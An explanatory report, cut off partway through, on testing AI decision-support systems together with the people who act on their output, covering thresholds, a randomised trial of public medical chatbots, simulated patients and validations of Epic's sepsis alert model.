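# Testing AI Systems Within the Decision Process They Feed, and Accuracy Thresholds for Refusing Deployment

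## What a test of the whole decision process measures

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to someone else. Software marks a breast scan as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. A face-matching camera alerts a shop guard, who decides whether to approach the customer. The *operator* is the person who receives the AI's output and acts on it or dismisses it, though in some newer arrangements a second piece of software fills this role. The outcome depends on both the AI and the operator, and a tester can measure the AI alone or the two together. A *model-only test* scores the AI's outputs against correct answers, with no person acting on them. A *workflow test* scores the decisions or outcomes of the whole process, including what people do with the AI's output.

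Developers of a new decision tool generally begin by testing the model alone on benchmark data. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that the resulting scores do not measure what would happen if a person used the tool for help. An institution that buys a system based on such a score is therefore guessing how its own staff will perform with it.

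### One case from input to outcome

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney from trapped urine, and only some infants who have it have a blockage. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a blockage from an infant's ultrasound image. If that probability is above the *operating threshold*, the score above which a system raises a flag, alert or match, a flag appears on the urologist's screen. The urologist weighs the flag against the rest of the file and accepts or dismisses it. Accepting it leads to an action, such as a further scan or surgery, and then to an outcome, such as a healthy kidney or an unnecessary operation.

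Testers can stop at any point along this path. At the input, they check whether the cases arriving in real use resemble the ones the developers worked with. *The silent trial* describes a model for obstructive hydronephrosis whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the researchers ran it on live patients. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.) The live cases differed from the developers' cases in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney, and the image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of live cases.

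The researchers found the fault with a *silent trial*, which means running a system on live cases while hiding its outputs from the people making the decisions. *STEP* (2026) describes a version for digital pathology in which the testers also freeze the model, so that it does not change during the trial. A silent trial exposes the software to missing data and late results that a tidy stored dataset would not contain. It is still a model-only test, because the decision-makers never see the system's flags and so cannot misread or ignore them. *AI as an intervention* recommends scoring silent trials on a near-term measure that correlates with the outcome of interest. This makes the trial more informative about patients, but the correlation may not hold once clinicians respond to the flags.

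Evaluators of chatbots and AI agents mainly distinguish the "model" from the "system", which is the model plus its search tools, filters and connections to other software. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), recommends testing the system through the same access that users have, with the same tools and safeguards attached. A bare model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service system built on it might invent a refund policy, and only the second mistake costs a shop money. But a system test in which no customer reads the answer and acts on it is still a model-only test in the sense used here.

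To learn how operators respond, testers have to show them the output and record what they decide. Testers look for both *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and the opposite habit of dismissing alerts. An exercise with old cases can measure both, although a doctor may read more carefully than usual when no patients are waiting. The exercise also cannot show whether a decision leads to action. Acting on an accepted flag still requires an appointment, a free scanner and a parent who comes back. To find out whether that happens, the institution needs a *pilot*, a limited period of real use in which outputs affect real decisions.

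Outcomes come last and are the hardest to interpret. If most of the flagged infants do well, they might have done just as well without the model. The test needs a *comparator*, meaning whatever testers measure the AI-supported process against, such as existing practice, the person alone or the AI alone. Testers usually make the comparison fair by assigning the AI's help at random. Even then, a disappointing result doesn't reveal its cause. Wang and Baiocchi note that a trial may show no benefit because the tool delivers useful advice in an unhelpful way, so it is useful to record the flags and the responses as well as the outcomes.

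Full tests of this kind are rare, even in medicine. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues examined the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. They could link only 2.5 percent to registered prospective trials, and only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (HealthDay, 2026).

### The Pentagon's four levels

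The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes a similar sequence official. It sets out four kinds of testing, drawn from frameworks by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that this office is now the Super Intelligence Office and that its head promised to continue existing programs without interruption.

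Model testing comes first and uses data the developers set aside. Engineers then do integration testing, adding the AI component to the larger system one step at a time and watching for behavior that neither had alone. The guidebook mentions a dirty camera lens and a new lightweight hardware part as changes that could disrupt a component. The altered image format in the kidney study is the same kind of fault.

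Human-systems testing covers thirteen concepts, including workload, usability, trust and whether operators know the system's limits. The guidebook defines an operator's trust as well calibrated when reliance on the system matches the system's performance. It also recommends judging the quality of training on representative service members rather than on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and checking whether information stays understandable when workload spikes. Operational testing puts everything together under realistic mission conditions because, the guidebook says, an isolated model in a laboratory is likely to behave quite differently in real use.

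The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to do part of this. They must evaluate how the model interacts with other components, with the human-machine team and with the system as a whole, and they must keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it excludes chatbots and the agents built on them. It also sets no general pass mark, because each program defines its required performance along with its other requirements.

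It is unclear how closely practice follows these documents. Nine months after the manual took effect, *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) still described test and evaluation as focused on the technical artifact and not on how it fits together with its operators.

### The same flags, two kinds of staff

An example shows how much the operator can change. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cases, and the condition it looks for is present in 200 of them. The *base rate*, the share of cases with the condition, is then 2 percent. The system's *sensitivity*, the share of those cases that it flags, is 90 percent, so it flags 180 of the 200. Its *specificity*, the share of cases without the condition that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 95 percent, so it wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800 cases, or 490. The *positive predictive value*, the share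 of flags that are correct, is 180 out of 670, or about 27 percent.

Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, because the system is correct on 9,490 of the 10,000 cases, or 94.9 percent, while a system that never flagged anyone would be correct on about 98 percent. The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 of the 10,000 cases were real, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 45 true flags and about 498 false ones, so only 8 percent of flags would be correct. A positive predictive value measured on a test set with many real cases will therefore not hold in a setting where real cases are rare.

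Staff in one office are selective and act on 80 percent of the true flags and 40 percent of the false ones. Staff in another are compliant and act on 98 percent of all flags, regardless of what is in the file. Before the test, the agency decided to deploy the system only if the process led to action on at least 85 percent of real cases and to no more than 300 wrong actions.

| | Real cases | Share of the 200 | People without the condition |
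|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the model | 180 | 90% | 490 |
| Actions by selective staff | 144 | 72% | 196 |
| Actions by compliant staff | about 176 | 88% | about 480 |
| The agency's limits | at least 170 | at least 85% | at most 300 |

Someone who compared the model's 90 percent with the required 85 would pass the system, but both workflows fail. The selective staff are right more often than the flags, with 42 percent of their actions correct compared with 27 percent of the flags, but they discard 36 real cases. The compliant staff keep nearly all the real cases, but they also act on almost every false flag, against people who have done nothing to deserve it.

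The two failures need different repairs. If the selective staff keep their habits, their workflow will fail however sensitive the model is, because even at 100 percent sensitivity they would act on only 160 of the 200 cases. They need better evidence with each flag, or more time. A better model would be enough for the compliant staff, since a specificity of about 97 percent would bring their wrong actions under 300. To pass with the current model, staff would have to act on about 95 percent of the true flags and dismiss roughly two in five of the false ones.

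The table leaves out the 20 real cases that the system did not flag. Staff may find some of these on their own, but they may find fewer than they used to if the absence of a flag reassures them. A proper workflow test therefore follows the unflagged cases too.

It also treats the staff's habits as constant, which they seldom are. People who see nearly three false flags for every true one may begin to ignore flags (alert fatigue), or may stop checking and simply comply. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects that a trial could measure. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a person gets the AI's help for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change when that person has had the help all along. The two add up to the global effect, which is what an institution wants to know before it gives the tool to everyone. The skilling effect is the difference in outcomes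 between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it, so it includes any loss of skill.

A short test mostly captures the immediate effect. If that effect is positive but habituation has a larger negative effect, a tool that looks helpful in its first week makes things worse by the end of the year. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 randomized trials in their review dealt with such changes. Their mathematical comparison also disfavors a common design that randomly switches the AI on and off from case to case, because the same person carries habits from the assisted cases into the unassisted ones. They propose randomizing the decision-makers instead, so that some always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times.

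### Choosing the operating threshold

People often use "the threshold" to mean two things. The *operating threshold* is the setting inside the system that determines which cases get a flag. The *deployment threshold* is the minimum performance, fixed before testing, that the system must meet for the institution to put it into use or keep using it. In the example, the 85 percent and the 300 wrong actions make up the deployment threshold, while the operating threshold is the score that produced the 670 flags. Lowering the operating threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false flags, so a test result holds only for the setting tested, and a vendor who changes the setting afterward has in effect supplied a different system.

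The best operating threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a case is real, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case does harm only if it is not real, so the expected cost of a flag is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it alone does harm only if it is real, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

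p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a real case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Conversely, setting a threshold of 0.1 means accepting nine false positives for each true positive, as Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. An institution that keeps the software's default of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

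Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of the rule in which correct decisions can also have costs and benefits. Each of the two costs in the formula is then the difference between the wrong decision and the right one. His example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes 23 percent, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment at just under 4 percent, even though the payment is almost certainly legitimate.

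All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that about one in ten of the cases with a score of 10 percent turn out to be real. Many systems' scores are not, often because real cases are scarce and developers train on a set with equal numbers of real and other cases. The scores then reflect a base rate of 50 percent. Elkan gives a correction for when only the base rate differs. With it, a score of 90 percent from such a model corresponds to a probability of only about 16 percent where 2 percent of cases are real.

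The formula also assumes that staff act on every flag. The selective staff act on twice as large a share of true flags as of false ones, which halves the relative cost of a false flag. Using their response rates in the derivation lowers the best threshold from 10 percent to about 5 percent. That result rests on two unlikely assumptions, that reviewing a flag costs nothing and that staff would treat many more, weaker flags as they treated the earlier ones. An institution can calculate a starting threshold from costs, but it has to observe how its staff respond to flags before settling on a final one.

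### Three kinds of deployment threshold

The decision to deploy could in principle also depend on how many wrong actions one real case is worth. Millard and colleagues explain a measure called net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by the exchange rate that the threshold implies. It can be applied to actions instead of flags. If one real case is worth nine wrong actions, the selective staff score about 122 cases and the compliant staff about 123, practically a tie, and both beat doing nothing, which scores zero. If a real case is worth only four wrong actions, the selective staff score higher, 95 to 56. If it is worth nineteen, the compliant staff score higher, 151 to 134.

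If the alternative were to do nothing, weighing total benefit against total harm would favor deploying either workflow, but the agency's limits rule out both. The argument for limits is that wrong actions harm different people from those who benefit from correct ones, and there is no agreed way to weigh the harm against the benefit. Limits cap the harm to one group, however much the other gains. However, an institution that uses them will sometimes refuse a system that would have done more good than harm.

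The simplest deployment threshold is a fixed floor, like the 85 percent in the example. Anyone can check it, and it means the same thing to the vendor and the public. But it ignores how well staff do without the AI. If staff working alone act on 65 percent of real cases, the selective workflow's 72 percent is an improvement, yet it fails the threshold. If they act on 92 percent, a workflow that scores between 85 and 92 percent would pass even though it made things worse.

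Where an absolute threshold is hard to define, Singapore AISI recommends a comparative one, with human performance, an earlier version or a similar system as the reference. An institution that compares the AI with its current practice must measure that practice as carefully as it measures the AI, which many have never done. It must also decide how much worse than the reference the AI can be and still be acceptable, which trial statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. If the current practice is bad, a system can pass by matching it.

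The third kind is a limit on harm. It may be a ceiling, like the 300 wrong actions, or a list of failures that the institution will not accept however good the average is. Singapore AISI takes the second approach for what it calls no-tolerance or low-tolerance failure modes, where any failure in testing means a repair and a new test. A ceiling of 300 wrong actions in total limits volume as well as error. The selective staff stay well under it at 10,000 cases but would exceed it at 20,000, with 392 wrong actions. A limit of 3 percent of cases would let the number of people harmed grow with the caseload. Limits on rare harms are also harder to test, because the lower the permitted error rate, the more cases testers need to show that a system stays within it.

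An institution can combine the three kinds, as the example does with a floor and a ceiling. It has to set the numbers before the test produces results. Otherwise, an agency that wanted the system could see the selective staff's 72 percent and persuade itself that 70 had always been a sensible floor, or see 480 wrong actions and settle on a ceiling of 500.

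## Chatbots for public medical advice: a randomised test with users

The operator of an AI system need not be a trained professional. When someone with a bad headache asks a chatbot what to do, the same person supplies the facts, reads the reply and decides whether to call an ambulance. Usually no doctor sees the exchange. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a workflow test of this arrangement. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.)

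Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, from a common cold to a hemorrhage around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate, and the researchers combined their lists. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

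The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and participants did not know which model they had. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

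For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The researchers counted the list of conditions as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. They also tested each model without participants, giving it the full text of every scenario and asking it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
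|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Relevant condition: participants | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | just under half |
| Right level of care: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |
| Right level of care: participants | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group's figures in the table are estimates from the published statistics. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users combined. If the chatbot users named one about a third of the time, the control group did so a little under half of the time. The differences in how often the groups chose the right level of care were too small to be statistically significant. All four groups together chose correctly in 43 percent of cases, and the test statistics imply that each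 chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group.

Knowing what kind of care to seek matters more than naming the condition, because a person with a brain hemorrhage needs to get to a hospital whether or not they can name what is wrong. The models alone averaged about 95 percent on identifying conditions but only 56 percent on choosing the right kind of care, where Llama 3 was right slightly less than half the time. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

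Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis plan in advance but did not set a deployment threshold. All three models would have passed if a health service had required them to name a relevant condition in 90 percent of cases, but they would have failed on both outcomes if it had required chatbot users to do better than people using their usual sources.

The participants were not ill, which limits how far the results apply. They had no pain or fear to push them toward a decision. A real patient can also answer a question like "where does it hurt?" without rereading a page of text. The scenarios covered common conditions, which may suit search engines, and the researchers note that rarer ones might give different results. They also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault kept the chatbot from replying, which is reasonable in an experiment but leaves out a kind of failure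 that real users would face. Nobody observed whether a participant would really have gone to the hospital. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, found the same gap in experiments and surveys on self-diagnosis with chatbots, which rested largely on what people said they would do.

### Where the information went missing

To find out why people did so much worse than the models, the researchers searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had suggested. At least one relevant condition came up in 65.7 percent of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0 percent with Llama 3 and 73.2 percent with Command R+. On average, success fell from about 95 percent when the models were given the full scenario to about 69 percent in the conversations, and then by a larger margin to about a third in the participants' final answers.

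The first drop occurred partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the chatbot needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

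Two conversations with GPT-4o about the brain hemorrhage show how much a missing detail could matter. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly sent that user to emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, which partly justifies the different advice. But a doctor who heard the three shared symptoms would have asked how the headache began, and patients cannot be expected to know that they should mention this.

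The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with the user. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. In another conversation, the model recommended a partial US phone number and advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK.

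The second drop happened after the chatbot had replied. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random, so the conversation gave participants little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back information on purpose and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Some users managed well. One noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

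The two losses need different fixes, as with the selective and compliant staff in the earlier example. A chatbot could reduce the first by interviewing the user before answering. To reduce the second, it would have to give a clear recommendation instead of a short list. A test that gives the model a complete written case would not detect either improvement. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such cases and what a patient first types the "preformulation gap". It proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans, such as waiting until morning.

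### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing with human participants takes time and money, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results. One was a set of 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They chose questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60 percent, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but a model's score on the questions for a scenario had almost no relation to how well people did on that scenario when using the model. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

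The other low-cost test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which was told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, put the scenario into simple language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. It then talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of scenario and model, for a total of 300 conversations.

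The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3 percent. Both figures are well above those of the real participants, but the first is far below what the models achieved alone, so the simulation reproduced part of the loss. It was much worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating simulated scores to human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people also scored ten points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are as wide as ±0.51, so a moderate relation remains possible.

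The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot chose different levels of care. A simulation without that variation cannot estimate what share of patients would stay home when they should not.

### Whether newer models change the result

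Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the study in February 2026. OpenAI objected that it had phased out the model in the study and that its current models were much better, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

The objection is right that the study does not show how people would fare with a chatbot released this year. However, greater medical knowledge alone could not have raised users' scores for identifying conditions by much, because the models already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had all the facts. A newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from the user and at making its advice clear. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether people using them would also do better.

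Even when tested on written cases without users, newer models have not always done better. In one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency in 42.0 percent of 112 responses and its successor GPT-5 in 45.5 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Both recognized all 28 emergencies and erred only on less urgent cases. A study cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, a newer consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8 percent of cases suitable for care at home.

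The clearest result in the other direction comes from a study of doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). In it, 46 physicians who assess skin conditions in their work each answered 16 questions, with and without a model's help, and were more accurate with it. The invitation had not told them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The "false reliance" in the title is a form of automation bias. The public in the British study had nearly the opposite problem, often failing to use a correct suggestion on their screen.

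The newer model is not the only explanation for the gain. The physicians received questions that someone else had written, so most of the first loss could not occur, and their training helped them judge the reply. But expertise does not guarantee a gain. In an earlier trial cited by Bean and colleagues, a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. The later discussion of pretrial risk scores again compares a person alone, AI alone and both together.

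A study of a Google chatbot tested the part of the task that went wrong first in the British trial. The chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can interview patients under supervision. But the study had no comparison group, Google's parent company funded it, and patients at home have no physician watching.

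A much larger trial with the public, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and compared help from DeepSeek's chatbots with an ordinary search engine. It ended in July 2025, but its results do not appear to have been published. Until they are, or until someone repeats the British trial with current models, there is no good reason to assume either that the public still gets nothing from a chatbot or that the problem has gone away.

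### Cheap tests first, people before deployment

Probably the most common practical objection to workflow tests is that developers release new models every few months, so a test with people may be out of date by the time it is finished. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) accept that such tests are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, since researchers need ethics approval and have to recruit and measure participants. They propose three tiers. Developers would first screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, then use surrogates (software that imitates human users) to try out ways for people and AI to work together. They would run tests with real participants last, and only for systems close to deployment or in fields where nobody yet knows how well people and AI perform together.

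They add that researchers could lower the cost by sharing testing platforms and hiring participants in bulk, as clinical trials already do. The British trial suggests that testing takes less time and money than the objection implies. Data collection took less than eight weeks, and paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £2,900, excluding platform fees and the time of the doctors and researchers. The Chinese trial enrolled nearly five times as many people in a little over nine weeks. Most of the delay in the British trial came after data collection, with almost 16 months between the last response and publication. A company testing its own chatbot would not have to wait for a journal, but it would still have to decide which updates require a new test. A change in how the chatbot asks questions or presents its advice seems a stronger reason to retest than a higher exam score.

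The order of the tiers carries a risk, because a poor screening test can reject the wrong models. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which maximizing an AI's accuracy alone could make the human-AI team perform worse, since people found the more complex model harder to predict. In the British trial, Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions when tested alone. It mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't reliably rank the three models, but they give little support for choosing between them on the first tier's score.

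Surrogates are the weakest part of the proposal. Kulveit and colleagues concede that current ones probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the diversity of real users, so they would use them only for screening and early design work. But early design work needs to find the cases where people go wrong, and the British simulation did this badly. A developer who improved a chatbot on the scenarios where the simulated patients failed might have been working on the wrong scenarios.

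The result rules out treating a good score with simulated patients as evidence that real ones will be safe, but it does not rule out surrogates in general. Bean and colleagues tested one simulator with one set of instructions and compared scenarios with one another. A developer usually wants to know which of two versions of a chatbot is better for users, and three models are too few to show whether a simulator can predict this. A simulator can also expose plain faults, such as a chatbot giving the wrong country's emergency number, without closely resembling a patient.

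Newer simulators are more elaborate, but their makers mostly check them for realism. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise like that found in real patients' communication, and human raters gave its conversations an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked with 48 virtual patients and rated how well each one matched its assigned personality, education and memory. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a language model judged 96.6 percent of the medical facts expressed by the simulated patients to be accurate. That check doesn't catch omissions, and the British conversations often went wrong because people left out information.

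Research on simulated users outside medicine has run into the same difficulty. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in a popular benchmark for AI agents cannot decline its assigned goal, so its willingness is fixed from the start. A simulated patient of this type would never decide that the chatbot was useless and stop using it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones on measures such as spelling mistakes and capitalization, and notes that it is not obvious in advance which measures would predict the quality of the resulting assistant.

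A more useful check would be whether a simulator reproduces the results of a trial with people, including how often participants choose the wrong level of care and in which scenarios. Bean and colleagues have published their data and full scenarios, so makers of medical simulators can already run this check. A simulator that passed would belong in the second tier, at least for similar patients and chatbots, but the developer would still need to test with real participants before release.

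## Hospital prediction models: sepsis alerts and silent trials

Unlike a chatbot's answer, a hospital alert appears without a request, often while the nurse or doctor who receives it is busy with another patient. Many US hospitals use such alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but early sepsis looks like many milder illnesses.

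Epic Systems builds the widely used Epic Sepsis Model into its electronic medical records. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the latest vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes the operating threshold, which each health system sets, an alert prompts a clinician to consider sepsis. The clinician may examine the patient, order a blood culture and antibiotics, or dismiss the alert. The model produces 288 scores for one patient over a three-day stay, so testers have to decide whether to grade it once per patient or once per score.

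### The first Epic model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) was 0.63, while Epic's own studies had put it between 0.76 and 0.83. At the threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 843 of which involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

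The researchers also compared the model with existing practice. Only 183 of the correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time. Clinicians had treated the other 660 promptly anyway, so most of the correct flags would have added little.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. Michigan Medicine quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients. Tests at other hospitals produced results closer to Michigan's figure than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

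Timing was also a problem because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* puts the model's reported accuracy at 87 percent, falling to 53 percent on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. That is little better than a coin toss, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) also reports. Including scores from after a doctor has acted therefore overstates the model's own ability to detect sepsis.

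### Version 2 and what AUROC leaves out

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model and lets each hospital system tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) in four US health systems. To compare results across the four, they set the operating threshold in each so that the model flagged 60 percent of sepsis cases.

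| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| High scores per correct one, 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

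The new version beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, whose AUROC was 0.85. This can happen because of how testers calculate the AUROC. They move the operating threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, and at each setting they plot the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged. The AUROC is the area under the resulting curve.

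Both axes of the ROC curve are shares within a group, so the size of the groups does not affect the result. At MetroHealth the model wrongly flagged only 4 percent of patients without sepsis, but there were more than 50 such patients for every one with sepsis. Oregon had a higher rate of false flags, but sepsis was over three times as common there. The area under the curve also covers every threshold, including ones that no ward could tolerate. A high AUROC shows that the model ranks patients well, but not how many false alerts the staff will get (the *alert burden*).

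Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital system would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. When they suppressed further alerts for eight hours after each one, there were far fewer alerts, but most were still false. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) tested version 2 and concluded that false positives could limit its usefulness unless hospitals choose the threshold carefully.

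The table also omits patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or only about 42 percent of all cases. A hospital that required 60 percent sensitivity would need to say whether patients without a usable score count as missed.

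The results are also harder to interpret because clinicians saw the alerts. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened. An alert that prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics could therefore help the patient meet this definition, and the alert would then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and staff had already been getting alerts from the old model. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

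The new version seems to have largely fixed the old one's timing problem. When the researchers used only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used for suspected sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

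### Scoring patients or scoring alerts

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a Boston-area hospital network. The model was running silently, so its alerts could not have influenced treatment. Tufts had not tuned it, and the researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

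They first evaluated it per patient, as most clinical studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each true one.

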